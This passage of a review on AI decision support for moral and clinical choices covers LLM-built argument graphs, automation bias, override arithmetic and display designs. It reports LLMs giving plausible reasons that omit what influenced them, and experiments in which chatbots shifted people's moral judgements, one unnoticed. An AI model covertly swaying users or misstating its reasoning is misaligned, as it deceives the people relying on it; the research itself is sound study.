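An objection can change the advice for one patient or for everyone the same arguments apply to. Dejl and colleagues call these local and global contestation. Their system, ArgEval, uses a large language model (LLM), a program trained on large amounts of text, to read clinical guidelines and write general arguments for and against each treatment. The LLM also gives each argument an initial strength and a condition for when it applies, such as the patient's age. For a particular patient, the LLM extracts the relevant facts from a description. ArgEval then drops the arguments whose conditions the patient doesn't meet and uses DF-QuAD to score each treatment from the remaining arguments.

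The test concerned glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. The researchers created 360 patient descriptions by combining ages, sexes, tumour locations, levels of everyday functioning and tumour marker results. An oncologist helped write and review rules that labelled each of nine treatments as recommended, maybe recommended or not recommended for each patient, which gave 3,240 labels.

The researchers then corrected the advice for one patient, for whom ArgEval had ranked both surgery and high-dose radiotherapy too high. They slightly strengthened the arguments against the high dose and weakened those for it by a similarly small amount. Surgery was unsuitable because of the tumour's location. The arguments already covered this, but the LLM had failed to extract the fact, so the researchers clarified two descriptions of what it should extract. Across all the patients, the share of scores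 that matched the labels rose from 80.1% to 87.8%.

This is a large gain from one correction, but the circumstances were favourable. The researchers deliberately chose a version of ArgEval with moderate performance, and the labels came from a fixed set of rules, so the same mistake was likely to recur across many patients. The measure is also lenient, because it counts a score of 0.4 as a match for both "maybe recommended" and "not recommended". Without any argument graph, the same LLM matched 87.75% of the 3,240 labels, about three fewer than the corrected system.

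Shared arguments spread mistakes in the same way. The versions of ArgEval matched between 44% and 88% of the labels, depending on the LLM and the settings. The researchers attribute the variation to flaws in the general arguments, which affect every later patient. If a nurse lowered the weight of all refusals after meeting one confused patient, lucid patients' refusals would count for less too. A conditional argument such as "if an assessment finds that the patient lacks capacity, the refusal counts for less" is safer. It would be sensible to let the nurse change the current patient's case at once, but have someone test the change on past cases before it affects anyone else.

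### When a language model writes the arguments

An explanation is faithful if it describes the process that actually produced the output. Dejl and colleagues cite research showing that LLMs can write plausible reasons for their answers while leaving out factors that influenced them. They argue that ArgEval's explanations are faithful by construction, because the program calculates each score from the graph it shows the user.

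That is true of the calculation. Anyone with the graph and the DF-QuAD formula can get the same score, and changing a strength has exactly the effect the formula predicts. But the LLM wrote the arguments, chose their initial strengths and extracted the facts about the patient, and the graph doesn't show why the LLM gave an argument 0.7 instead of 0.5. The LLM might have based that number on the guideline or on something irrelevant in the wording.

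Baldi and colleagues' risk figure also comes from a separate system, but a person can at least inspect that system's written rules.

Someone can partly check an LLM by changing a detail that shouldn't matter and seeing whether the extracted facts or the scores change. ArgEval's test patients would suit this check because the researchers varied the patient's sex while treating it as irrelevant to treatment. Checking the initial strengths is harder. Someone could reword a guideline without changing its meaning, have the LLM score the arguments again, and compare the results. If a strength moved from 0.7 to 0.5, a nurse would have good reason to distrust a recommendation that depended on it, even if the graph showed the arithmetic accurately.

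## Errors in following and in overriding machine advice

A nurse who can inspect a recommendation may still follow bad advice or override good advice. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice even when other available information contradicts it. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka describes two errors this bias can cause. A commission error is acting on a wrong instruction without checking it, or despite evidence against it. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine didn't flag it.

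Suppose the patient who refuses the medicine thinks the nurse is a burglar. If the nurse withholds the medicine just because the screen recommends doing so, that is probably a commission error. Never checking whether the patient understands the choice, because no warning about capacity appeared, is an omission error. Baldi and colleagues' program makes the omission error more likely because it has no argument that connects the patient's confusion to the refusal.

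People can err by following wrong machine advice or by rejecting good advice. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) reports that following wrong advice was the most common error in studies of people working with AI. Psychologists use the term algorithm aversion for a reluctance to take advice from an algorithm that people would accept from a person. Reducing one error can increase the other. In *Beyond Recommender* (2024), an AI that played devil's advocate made people follow wrong advice less often but also reject right advice more often.

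Skitka's first experiment measured both errors. Eighty students flew simulated flights, tracking a target while responding to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half had an automated aid that alerted them to events and told them what to do. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always accurate. The aid gave no prompt for six events, and students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid gave a wrong instruction for six other events, and students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions.

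Even so, students with the aid did better overall than those without it, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68. But a student who did exactly what the aid said, and nothing else, would have scored 88, so human supervision added less than one point out of 100. The students gained 5.64 points by getting events right when the aid failed, and lost 4.97 on events where it was right. Some of the lost points probably came from slips rather than decisions to ignore the aid.

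### When overriding helps

Suppose there are two options, one of them right, and a program recommends the right one with probability p. A person overrides wrong advice at a rate w and right advice at a rate r. The share of right decisions is then

p(1 − r) + (1 − p)w.

A person who can override a program's advice will get more cases right than the program would alone only if w/r is greater than p/(1 − p), where p is the share of cases the program gets right, w is the share of its wrong advice that the person overrides, and r is the share of its right advice that the person overrides. If the advice is right 80% of the time, the person must override wrong advice at more than four times the rate at which they override right advice.

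If a program's advice is right 80% of the time, a nurse who overrides 50% of its wrong advice and 10% of its right advice raises the share of right decisions to 82%. A nurse who overrides 30% of the wrong advice and 10% of the right advice lowers it to 78%, despite being three times as likely to override wrong advice as right advice. To improve on the program, a nurse must be more than four times as likely to do so, or more than 19 times as likely if the program is right 95% of the time. A hospital therefore can't judge overrides by their number alone, and a nurse whose overrides improved decisions with an old program may worsen them with a more accurate one.

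The errors may also differ in seriousness. If following wrong advice does twice as much harm as overriding right advice, the required ratio at 80% accuracy falls from four to two. The ratio rises when there are more than two options, because a person who rejects a wrong recommendation can still choose another wrong option.

Some ability to spot bad advice is therefore not enough to make overrides helpful. The pilot study in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) found that people followed correct recommendations more often than incorrect ones. But people who saw which features had influenced the AI followed 62.5% of the incorrect recommendations and overrode the other 37.5%. If the advice is right 80% of the time, overriding at that rate would help only if people rejected fewer than about 9% of the correct recommendations.

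What the person would have decided alone also matters. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) assumes that researchers know each person's judgment before the advice appears. They can then compare the final decisions with those of the person alone, the AI alone, and the best possible combination of the two. A hospital could similarly have nurses record their own judgment before they see the program's recommendation. Otherwise a nurse who already meant to respect the refusal looks the same in the record as one whom the program persuaded.

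### Moral advice without an agreed answer

Identifying errors in following or overriding advice requires knowing which advice was wrong. People can check whether a gauge is in the red zone, but informed people can disagree about whether a refusal rated 9 should outweigh a risk rated 7. Researchers can compare decisions with those of experts, which assumes that the experts are right. More often, they randomly assign people to receive opposite advice and measure how far their judgments move. This doesn't show whether people made an error, because the advice that influenced them may have been good.

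Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2022), in *Zombies in the Loop?*, ran three such experiments in 2021 and analysed the answers of 1,593 people in the United States. Each participant imagined choosing between a friend and a stranger when hiring, raiding suspicious firms or filling a place on a kidney waiting list. In the hiring story, for example, the stranger was the better candidate. An adviser told participants that favouring the friend was either acceptable or unacceptable. They then marked their choice on a scale from 0 (friend) to 100 (stranger), and a mark below 50 counted as a decision for the friend.

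| Adviser | Chose the friend when told it was unacceptable | Chose the friend when told it was acceptable | Shift on the 100-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial person | 23% | 43% | 16.0 |
| Algorithm modelled on impartial people | 20% | 34% | 12.8 |
| Algorithm with an unknown basis | 21% | 32% | 11.0 |
| Convicted criminal | 28% | 27% | 1.6 (not statistically significant) |
| Algorithm modelled on convicted criminals | 15% | 36% | 17.5 |

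People disregarded advice from the criminal but not from the algorithm that supposedly imitated criminals. A warning about the source of a program's values may therefore do little to protect a nurse from bad advice.

Only people who were told that hiring the friend was unacceptable and still chose the friend went against the advice, and between 15% and 28% did so. People who hired the stranger after hearing that hiring the friend was acceptable didn't reject the advice, because it only permitted hiring the friend.

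Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, tested the same idea with answers that ChatGPT gave two weeks after its release in 2022. They asked it whether it was right to sacrifice one person to save five, and its answers were sometimes for and sometimes against. Participants read one of these answers and then judged a trolley problem. In the "bridge" version, pushing a stranger off a bridge would stop a runaway trolley from killing five people. In the "switch" version, a person could divert the trolley to a track where it would kill one.

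The advice changed judgments in both versions, even when people knew it came from a chatbot. Yet 80% said they would have made the same judgment without it. The analysis covers only 767 of the 1,851 recruits, because the rest failed to identify the adviser or the advice afterwards. The advice may have most affected the people who remembered it, so the effect across all recruits could be smaller.

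*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) reports that 63% of people whom ChatGPT advised to push in the bridge version of the trolley problem thought pushing was right, compared with 25% of those it advised against pushing. If pushing is in fact wrong, people overrode 37% of the wrong advice and 25% of the right advice. Assuming half the advice favours pushing, right and wrong advice are equally common, so these overrides helped on balance. If pushing is right, the percentages are reversed and the overrides did harm. The experiment therefore can't establish whether the overrides helped, because that depends on whether pushing is right.

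The 2025 paper also reports a new experiment, run in May 2023 with the old ChatGPT answers. The researchers removed the supporting argument from some answers and compared the judgments of 1,269 people. With an argument, 70% endorsed pushing when ChatGPT advised it and 27% when it advised against it. Without one, the figures were 77% and 23%. Removing the argument made no statistically significant difference, whether the advice was attributed to ChatGPT or to a human moral adviser. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people in a dilemma welcome any advice that relieves them of the choice. If so, a nurse might follow "slightly recommended" for the same reason, whatever arguments the screen displays.

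Ikeda (2024) tested the effect more widely in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, using two studies with 1,925 people. ChatGPT's advice had about as much influence on decisions as an expert's, but it had less influence on decisions based on negative emotions.

### Longer conversations with language models

Those experiments used a few sentences of advice from a system that newer versions have replaced. According to Krügel and colleagues, by the time the 2025 paper appeared, ChatGPT identified the trolley problem and no longer recommended either option. Newer experiments let people discuss a dilemma with a language model and test whether the effect lasts.

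In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two chatbots on GPT-4o, one that argued from moral rules and one that argued for whatever had the best overall consequences. In their first study, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the chatbots and judged it again. Two weeks later, they judged all 20 alone again.

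Lyu and colleagues used the answers to estimate separately how strongly each person was inclined to follow rules and to weigh consequences. Right after the discussions, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations on rules and 0.98 on consequences. Two weeks later, the gaps were 0.53 and 0.73. Each chatbot strengthened the inclination it argued for and left the other roughly unchanged.

That study had no group that discussed the dilemmas with a neutral partner, and it used the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some people may have remembered their answers. Still, the result makes any record of overrides harder to interpret. If nurses override a program less often after using it for six months, the program may have improved, or the nurses may have absorbed its priorities.

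In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people rated how immoral various acts were, from 1 to 9. For half of the acts, a chatbot then tried to lower ratings above 5 and raise ratings below 5. Low ratings rose from an average of 3.2 to 4.4 and reached 4.7 two weeks later. High ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and then to 6.8. Ratings barely moved after conversations with a neutral chatbot.

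The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift on a second attempt anyway, so some of the change could be due to that drift. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this out. They give the largest follow-up effect as 2.069 standard deviations in the abstract and 2.269 in the results, so the raw ratings are a better guide to its size. Participants found the two chatbots equally convincing, which Teng and colleagues take as a sign that people did not notice the attempt to persuade them. This is weak evidence, because a person can notice the attempt and still find it no more convincing than small talk.

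*Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) tested whether older people would change their judgment of a trolley problem after reading a language model's arguments for the opposite view. About 32% reversed their judgment in the switch version and 37% in the bridge version. Around two thirds kept their original judgment, which is evidence against the idea that people simply do what a chatbot tells them.

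Models released after the first ChatGPT have also given inconsistent advice. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) tested four models from 2024 and 2025 on 2,939 personal conflicts from an online forum. In 37.9% of the conflicts, the verdict stayed the same after small changes of wording but flipped when the researchers told the story from another point of view. Newer models may be steadier, but if a nurse and a patient's daughter each described the same refusal to one of the tested models, they could get opposite advice and each feel confirmed in their view.

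### Saying no to a machine and still following it

People often say they don't want moral advice from machines. The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* describes four studies by Myers and Everett (2025), in which 2,604 people were clearly more averse to artificial moral advisers than to human ones. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decisions, one participant wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer."

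The aversion to machine advice weakens when people see the advice. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, gave 642 people real dilemmas from a *New York Times* ethics column. Before seeing any advice, 72.6% preferred a human expert to ChatGPT. When shown the columnist's advice and GPT-4's, 53.2% of a group that saw source labels chose the columnist's, compared with 46.3% of a group that saw no labels.

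The fall from 72.6% is hard to interpret because the question changed too. The first group said whom they would rather ask, while the others said which advice was more useful. The two groups that saw the advice answered the same question, so the label seems to have reduced the share choosing GPT-4's advice by about seven percentage points.

These results conflict with the experiments on influence only if people know what influences them, and most of Krügel and colleagues' participants apparently did not. In *Robots in the moral loop*, participants who agreed with the robot gave their own reasons, such as that fewer people would die. They may have thought for themselves, or they may have adopted the robot's view and found reasons for it later.

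*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which people identified simulated figures as enemies or civilians, with the correct answers known to the experimenters. A robot then disagreed at random. People reversed their judgment in most of those cases, and they became much less accurate. A nurse's assurance that they never trust the program is therefore poor evidence that its advice has no effect on them.

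### What accountability changes

In their 2022 experiments, Krügel and colleagues told participants that nobody would learn whether they had followed the advice. A nurse usually has to explain such a decision to someone, which might make the nurse more careful.

In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested students on a simulated flight task. Students who had to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation bias errors, probably because people who expect to justify a decision check more of the available information.

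The evidence from professionals is weaker. *Automation bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) found that making experienced pilots accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who said they already felt accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors. But the researchers found this only in a later analysis, and careful pilots may be more likely both to check and to feel accountable. Pilots already answer for their flying every day, so being told by an experimenter that they are accountable may add little, and the same could be true of nurses.

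Later work supports the student result only in part. In a thesis on accountability and automation, Wilkins cites a 2017 study by Shah and Bliss as further evidence that accountability improves performance, but notes that little research has looked at people working with machines. Two-person crews in Skitka's research were no better than individuals at catching the automation's failures, so adding a second person may not help.

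Fewer commission errors would also not prove that accountability improves decisions, because accountability might simply make people override more advice. If the advice is right 80% of the time, that does more harm than good unless people can tell good advice from bad. The effect probably also depends on what they must explain. If a hospital asks for a written reason only when a nurse overrides the program, a nurse at the end of a long shift can avoid the extra work by following it.

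Self-interest can also lead people to accept machine advice too readily. Ostermaier, Uhl and Krügel (2023) conclude from their experiments that users take advantage of a bot's failures instead of correcting them. If withholding the medicine also saves the nurse a difficult half hour, the nurse may not scrutinise a recommendation to respect the refusal as closely as needed.

### Deliberately wrong advice to doctors

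Researchers can count errors in medical experiments because the diagnosis is known. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. In the main test, the researchers deliberately gave wrong suggestions for 12 of the 40 scans. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 45%.

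Accepting every suggestion would have given 70% correct answers. The least experienced group got about 62%, so it would have done better by accepting them all. Experience helped a good deal when the suggestions were wrong, but even the most experienced group got only about 71%.

Language models have a similar effect. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI. Each doctor worked through six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. One group got correct advice throughout and averaged about 85%. The other got advice with deliberate errors in three cases and averaged about 73%. If the whole gap came from those three cases, the errors lowered scores by roughly 23 percentage points on each. The course evidently did not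 make the doctors immune to bad advice, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped.

### Overrides at work

Outside experiments, people know more about each case and face the consequences of their decisions. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decided which reports to investigate. A program gave each report a risk score, and for a time a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. The researchers later worked out the scores the program should have shown.

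The staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They apparently noticed that the score did not fit what they knew about the family. But the study compares the faulty scores with those the program would have given without the fault, so it shows that people could catch a malfunction but provides less evidence about whether they could improve on the program when it worked properly.

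Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, examined whether judges improve on an algorithm's recommendations when they override them in deciding whether to release defendants before trial. Nobody can observe how a detained defendant would have behaved after release, so the researchers estimated it from differences between judges. When overriding the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have, and most did no better than if they had overridden it at random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. They seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked and to react less to striking events.

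Faulty scores contradicted facts that the hotline staff could see in the file, but the judges used a working algorithm, whose wrong forecasts may look exactly like its right ones. The judges' average results can also mislead, because a ban on overrides would have stopped the best judges along with the rest.

A nurse who finds that the patient mistakes them for a burglar, much like the hotline staff, can see something that the program left out. A nurse who accepts all the facts but thinks the refusal should count for less than 9 has no extra information. That opinion also can't be checked later, as the judges' forecasts can, because the patient's recovery would not show that it was right to force the medicine on someone who had refused it.

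## Ways of presenting advice and their measured effects

How a screen presents a recommendation may affect whether a nurse notices a mistake in it. Researchers have compared several kinds of display, mostly on questions with known answers, such as whether a house sold for a high price, and less often on moral questions.

### One result on four screens

Baldi and colleagues' program gives a weight of 9 to withholding the medicine and 7 to giving it. A hospital could show nurses this result in at least four ways:

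| Display | What the nurse sees | What the nurse learns | What the nurse can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare recommendation | "Slightly recommended: do not give the medicine" | Which action the program favors | The two figures and the principles behind them |
| Recommendation with margin and reasons | "Do not give the medicine (9 against 7)", with the refusal as the reason for it and the risk as the reason against | How close the result was and what each figure measures | How anyone arrived at 9 and 7 |
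| Both options, unranked | The arguments for and against each action | What each action gives up | Which action the program favors |
| First judgement, then advice | An empty form, followed by one of the other displays | Where the nurse and the program disagree | Any advice, until the nurse has filled in the form |

"Slightly" describes a two-point gap on a ten-point scale, between a refusal of 9 and a risk of 7. Baldi and colleagues give no rule for when a gap counts as slight. With these scores, a very reluctant patient is refusing an important medicine, and the nurse faces a serious loss either way. A refusal of 3 and a risk of 1 would produce the same gap, but then a mildly reluctant patient would be turning down a medicine that hardly matters. Without the scores, the recommendation reads the same in both cases. A nurse might also take "slightly" to mean that the program is unsure or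 that the choice is unimportant, but neither follows from scores of 9 and 7.

Leaving out the ranking is hard because numbers can imply one. If the screen shows a 9 beside the refusal and a 7 beside the risk, the nurse will see at once which is larger. Words such as "very reluctant" and "high risk" avoid this but are less precise. Listing the options side by side can also make them look equally defensible when they aren't. If the patient were fully competent, for example, forcing them to take medicine would be much harder to defend than accepting their refusal.

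None of these displays shows that the refusal figure doesn't account for the patient's confusion. A form where the nurse first records their own judgement at least gives them a chance to note that the patient seems confused before the figures draw attention elsewhere.

### Adding reasons to a recommendation

In early studies, people who received explained advice did better than people working alone, which seemed to support many researchers' expectation that explanations would help people tell good advice from bad. But *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that the programs in those studies were more accurate than their users. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people classified 51% of the reviews correctly alone and about 75% with the program's help. The program classified 87% correctly, so the people it helped would have done better by accepting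 all its answers.

Bansal and colleagues chose questions on which the program giving advice was about as accurate as people were. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. People who received the program's advice were more accurate than people or the program working alone. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over showing only how confident the program was. Explanations often raised accuracy when the advice was right and lowered it when the advice was wrong, so the two effects nearly cancelled out.

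In a pilot study with 150 people, the researchers also tried highlighting the words that supported each verdict, not just the recommended one. This made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but they did better overall when the program explained only its own verdict. In the main study, one version explained the alternative only when the program had low confidence. A hospital could similarly show both sides only when the margin is small, as it is for the refused medicine. But the version in the study did not significantly improve accuracy either.

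Effort may explain part of this. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) summarises an account by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) in which people weigh the effort of checking an explanation against the expected benefit, so accepting advice unchecked can be a deliberate choice. If this is right, explanations should help most when they make mistakes quick to spot. For example, the line "refusal rated 9; confusion not considered" would help a nurse more than a full page of arguments.

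The evidence from moral questions is mixed. In Krügel and colleagues' 2025 experiment, adding an argument to ChatGPT's advice on the bridge dilemma did not significantly change how many people followed it. But those who followed the advice rated it more plausible when it included an argument, with an average of 4.31 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 3.49 without one.

In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) found instead that people conformed more to an answer they believed came from an AI when it included a sentence or two of justification. The difference from bare answers was large (0.80 standard deviations). The researchers gave 165 people in Russia 18 moral dilemmas. Some participants first heard the supposed AI's answer, which was a recording, and in 12 of the dilemmas it went against common moral views.

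Venerina and colleagues describe their measure of conformity as the distance from the answers of people who received no advice, yet they treat a smaller distance as more conformity. That makes sense only if they measured the distance from the AI's answers.

If both results hold, it may be because reasons matter most when advice is surprising. Many people can imagine defending either answer to the bridge dilemma, so advice without reasons is enough to sway them. In interviews, people who heard the recording's odd answers without reasons tended to dismiss the AI as badly trained, while some who heard reasons thought it knew more about ethics than they did. A nurse might need little persuading to respect a lucid patient's refusal of medicine. A recommendation to force the medicine on that patient ought to alarm the nurse, but a fluent justification could remove the alarm.

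### Making people think first

Another approach is to change what people do before they can accept the advice. A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts quick judgement when someone is making a decision, such as a checklist or a requirement to rule out one other diagnosis. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three of these functions online with 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with less carbohydrate but a similar flavour.

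One group had no help. Two groups immediately saw a simulated AI's suggestion and explanation, and one of these also saw the AI's confidence whenever it was unsure. The other three groups each had a forcing step. One had to click a button to see the suggestion, one had to make their own choice first, and one had to wait 30 seconds.

The forcing steps significantly reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with showing the suggestion at once, but they did not eliminate it. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this reliance most. The steps helped people who enjoy demanding mental work more than others, so in a hospital they might most help the nurses who already think hardest about their decisions. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which concerns writing with AI, warns that too much interruption can add mental strain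 and make people perform worse.

Deciding first can also make people too reluctant to accept good advice. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) cites studies in which radiologists made less use of an AI's advice when they had to read the X-ray first, even though the AI was more accurate. In another study it cites, deciding first made no significant difference to accuracy. A nurse who has already written "give the medicine" may not want to back down. The hospital could ask the nurse for observations instead of a verdict, such as how strongly the patient refused and whether they seemed to understand. The nurse would then have less to defend, and could correct the program's inputs before it calculated anything.

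A program could also prompt people to think by arguing with them. *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (2025) reports an experiment in which groups discussed moral questions with or without an AI teammate. The researchers scored how far people backed their claims with reasons or qualifications. The average was 0.86 with a supportive AI, 0.77 with a contrarian one and 0.76 with no AI, so the supportive AI raised the score a little and the contrarian one had almost no effect. The score doesn't measure whether anyone reached a better conclusion, and people can give excellent reasons for a view the AI has just suggested.

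### Evidence without a recommendation

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Tim Miller proposed evaluative AI, a form of decision support that does not centre on a recommendation. The program may rule out unlikely options or suggest new ones. The person then picks a hypothesis to examine, asks for the evidence for and against it, perhaps compares it with another, and decides when to stop.

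A nurse might want to test the hypothesis that a patient's refusal is well considered. As supporting evidence, the program could show that the patient gave the same reason yesterday and that the daughter reports years of similar refusals. It could also show that the notes record confusion, which counts against the hypothesis, and leave the nurse to draw the conclusion.

Miller objects that the usual method, which he calls "recommend and defend", explains why the program might be right without helping people think through the alternatives. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, describes the difference as one of control, since a person who receives a recommendation can only react to it. Koon (2025) argues in *A Beautiful Mind* that some decisions will turn out badly whatever the method, and that people may regret them more if they relied on advice they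 can't justify. Koon suggests that people who have explored their own worries first will be more at peace with the result. These arguments are plausible, but Koon reports no experiment.

Le and colleagues did test the idea. They asked 302 people to judge from six features whether each of 12 houses would have a low, medium or high sale price. To generate the evidence, they used a formula called weight of evidence. For a clue x and a hypothesis h, the weight is

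log [P(x | h) / P(x | not h)].

Suppose 60% of high-priced houses have a fireplace and 30% of other houses do. A fireplace is twice as likely in a high-priced house, and the logarithm of 2 is positive, so a fireplace counts in favor of a high price. A clue with a ratio below 1 has a negative logarithm, so it counts against a high price. Adding up these logarithms, or weights, for all the clues gives a total for each price.

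One group saw the model's prediction with the evidence for it. A second saw the same evidence without being told which price it supported. The third saw the evidence for and against all three prices, with no prediction. The researchers also calculated a Brier score, which penalises confident mistakes, so lower scores are better. Someone who is 90% sure scores 0.01 if right and 0.81 if wrong.

| Display | Agreed with the model when it was wrong | Disagreed with the model when it was right | Brier score |
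|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction with its evidence | 73.9% | 17.8% | 0.29 |
| The same evidence, prediction hidden | 54.2% | 41.3% | 0.30 |
| Evidence for all three prices | 53.3% | 24.4% | 0.27 |

People who saw all the evidence made somewhat better judgements than either of the other groups and took no longer. But Le and colleagues had chosen the houses so that the model was wrong about half of them, which favours any display that weakens the model's influence. Compared with showing a prediction, showing all the evidence reduced agreement with wrong predictions by about 21 percentage points and agreement with right ones by about 7. If people behaved the same way with a better model, showing all the evidence would make their judgements worse overall once the model was right more than about 76% of the time. The real threshold is probably lower, because there were three prices to choose from,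 so people who rejected a wrong prediction could still choose another wrong price.

Evidence can mislead people just as a recommendation can. Le and colleagues asked another 95 people to explain their answers. For one house, the evidence pointed clearly to a medium price and everyone chose it, but the correct answer was high.

Kornowicz found no benefit from evaluative AI. He asked 375 people in Germany to estimate, from 20 personal characteristics, how likely each of four people was to earn more than the median income. He paid them up to £6 extra for accuracy.

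| Help given | People | Brier score | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation | 77 | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence for and against | 64 | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 81 | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence on request | 91 | 0.230 | 52 |

Kornowicz's version of evaluative AI, which gave evidence on request, had the worst score, close to the 0.25 that a person would get by always answering 50%. But the differences in accuracy were not statistically significant, and with only four estimates per person, the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit or harm. The differences in time were clearer. All three groups with evidence took longer than those with no help or only a recommendation.

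The two experiments conflict less than they seem. Kornowicz's model was right about 15 of the 20 people in his sample, or 75%, which is close to the accuracy at which the gains and losses in Le and colleagues' experiment would balance. He also put the evidence behind buttons, and more than a third of the people with buttons did not open all of it every time. When asked how they had decided, people without help mentioned about three of the characteristics on average, while those with buttons mentioned 1.6, so removing the recommendation evidently didn't make them study the case more closely.

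### Proposals to use argument graphs

Weight of evidence would be hard to use in the case of the refused medicine. It needs many past cases with known answers, and people disagree about when withholding the medicine was right. It also adds up clues separately, so the patient's confusion could count for or against an action but couldn't reduce the weight given to the refusal.

In *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026) propose using weighted argument graphs. Evidence and hypotheses both become arguments, so one piece of evidence can attack another, and the program ranks the hypotheses by their final strengths. In the paper's example, symptoms support or attack possible diagnoses, which in turn support or attack treatments. Antivirals and antibiotics tie with a final strength of 0.40, and a drug that opens the airways comes last at 0.31. A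 doctor can see the reasons for this ranking and change the weights or add arguments.

The authors regard the ranking as the system's preferences, not as a decision. That works when two treatments tie for first place, because the doctor still has to choose. But the refused-medicine case has only two actions, so ranking withholding the medicine above giving it is effectively a recommendation. To follow Miller's original idea, the screen would have to show the arguments without their final strengths, or report a tie whenever the strengths were close. Yin and colleagues also say it is unclear whether existing methods keep a ranking stable when the evidence changes slightly.

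*Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2026) suggests having a language model write the arguments and a separate program evaluate them. In its example, the arguments support prescribing a drug until a doctor adds that the patient has a condition that makes it unsafe. The program then re-evaluates the arguments and may advise against the drug. This approach would suit a nurse who wants to add an argument about capacity.

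Neither proposal includes a test on people. Vasileiou and colleagues list open questions, including whether correcting the arguments takes longer than working without them, whether the resulting decisions contain fewer errors, and how easily people can find mistakes. Until these are answered, nobody knows whether the method would help a nurse. Building a working tool wouldn't be enough to answer them. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes software that shows evidence for and against different diagnoses from images of skin cancer, but Kornowicz notes that nobody had tested it on users.

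### From house prices to a refused medicine

The time these displays take seems minor for a single decision. In Kornowicz's study, showing evidence added 10 to 16 seconds to each estimate, and the longest forced wait in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment was 30 seconds. A nurse can usually spare that for a seriously ill patient. The delay matters more on a ward where several patients refuse something every day, and Miller intended evaluative AI for fairly important decisions that don't come up often. Dislike of the extra step may be the bigger problem, because nurses who find a first-judgement form tiresome will soon learn to type whatever gets them past it.

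The measured benefits are harder to apply to the case of the refused medicine, because prices, incomes and carbohydrate amounts have correct values. Since there is no agreed answer about the medicine, a change in how often nurses override the program couldn't count as an improvement by itself.

Showing both sides has a separate advantage in an ethical case. The argument for giving the medicine still matters after the nurse has withheld it, because the patient may get worse. A nurse who has read that argument can tell the family what the decision put at risk and why. This differs from estimating a house's price, where the evidence for other prices no longer matters once people know the right one.

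Whether the nurse noticed what the program left out is one part of the bedside decision that has a factual answer. Researchers could put the patient's confusion in the notes, show the same 9 against 7 on each of the four screens, and count how many nurses raised the question of capacity before deciding. Fewest would probably raise it after seeing the bare recommendation. A form that included a question about whether the patient understood the refusal would probably prompt the most nurses to raise it, but mainly because of that question, which a hospital could add to any of the four screens.

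## What makes the person who decides responsible

A nurse who gives medicine against a program's recommendation has clearly made their own decision. It is less clear how responsible a nurse is for following the recommendation, or whether either nurse should be blamed for a fault in the rules. Philosophers usually approach such questions by asking what the person contributed to the outcome, what they understood and what else they could have done.

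### Cause, understanding and choice

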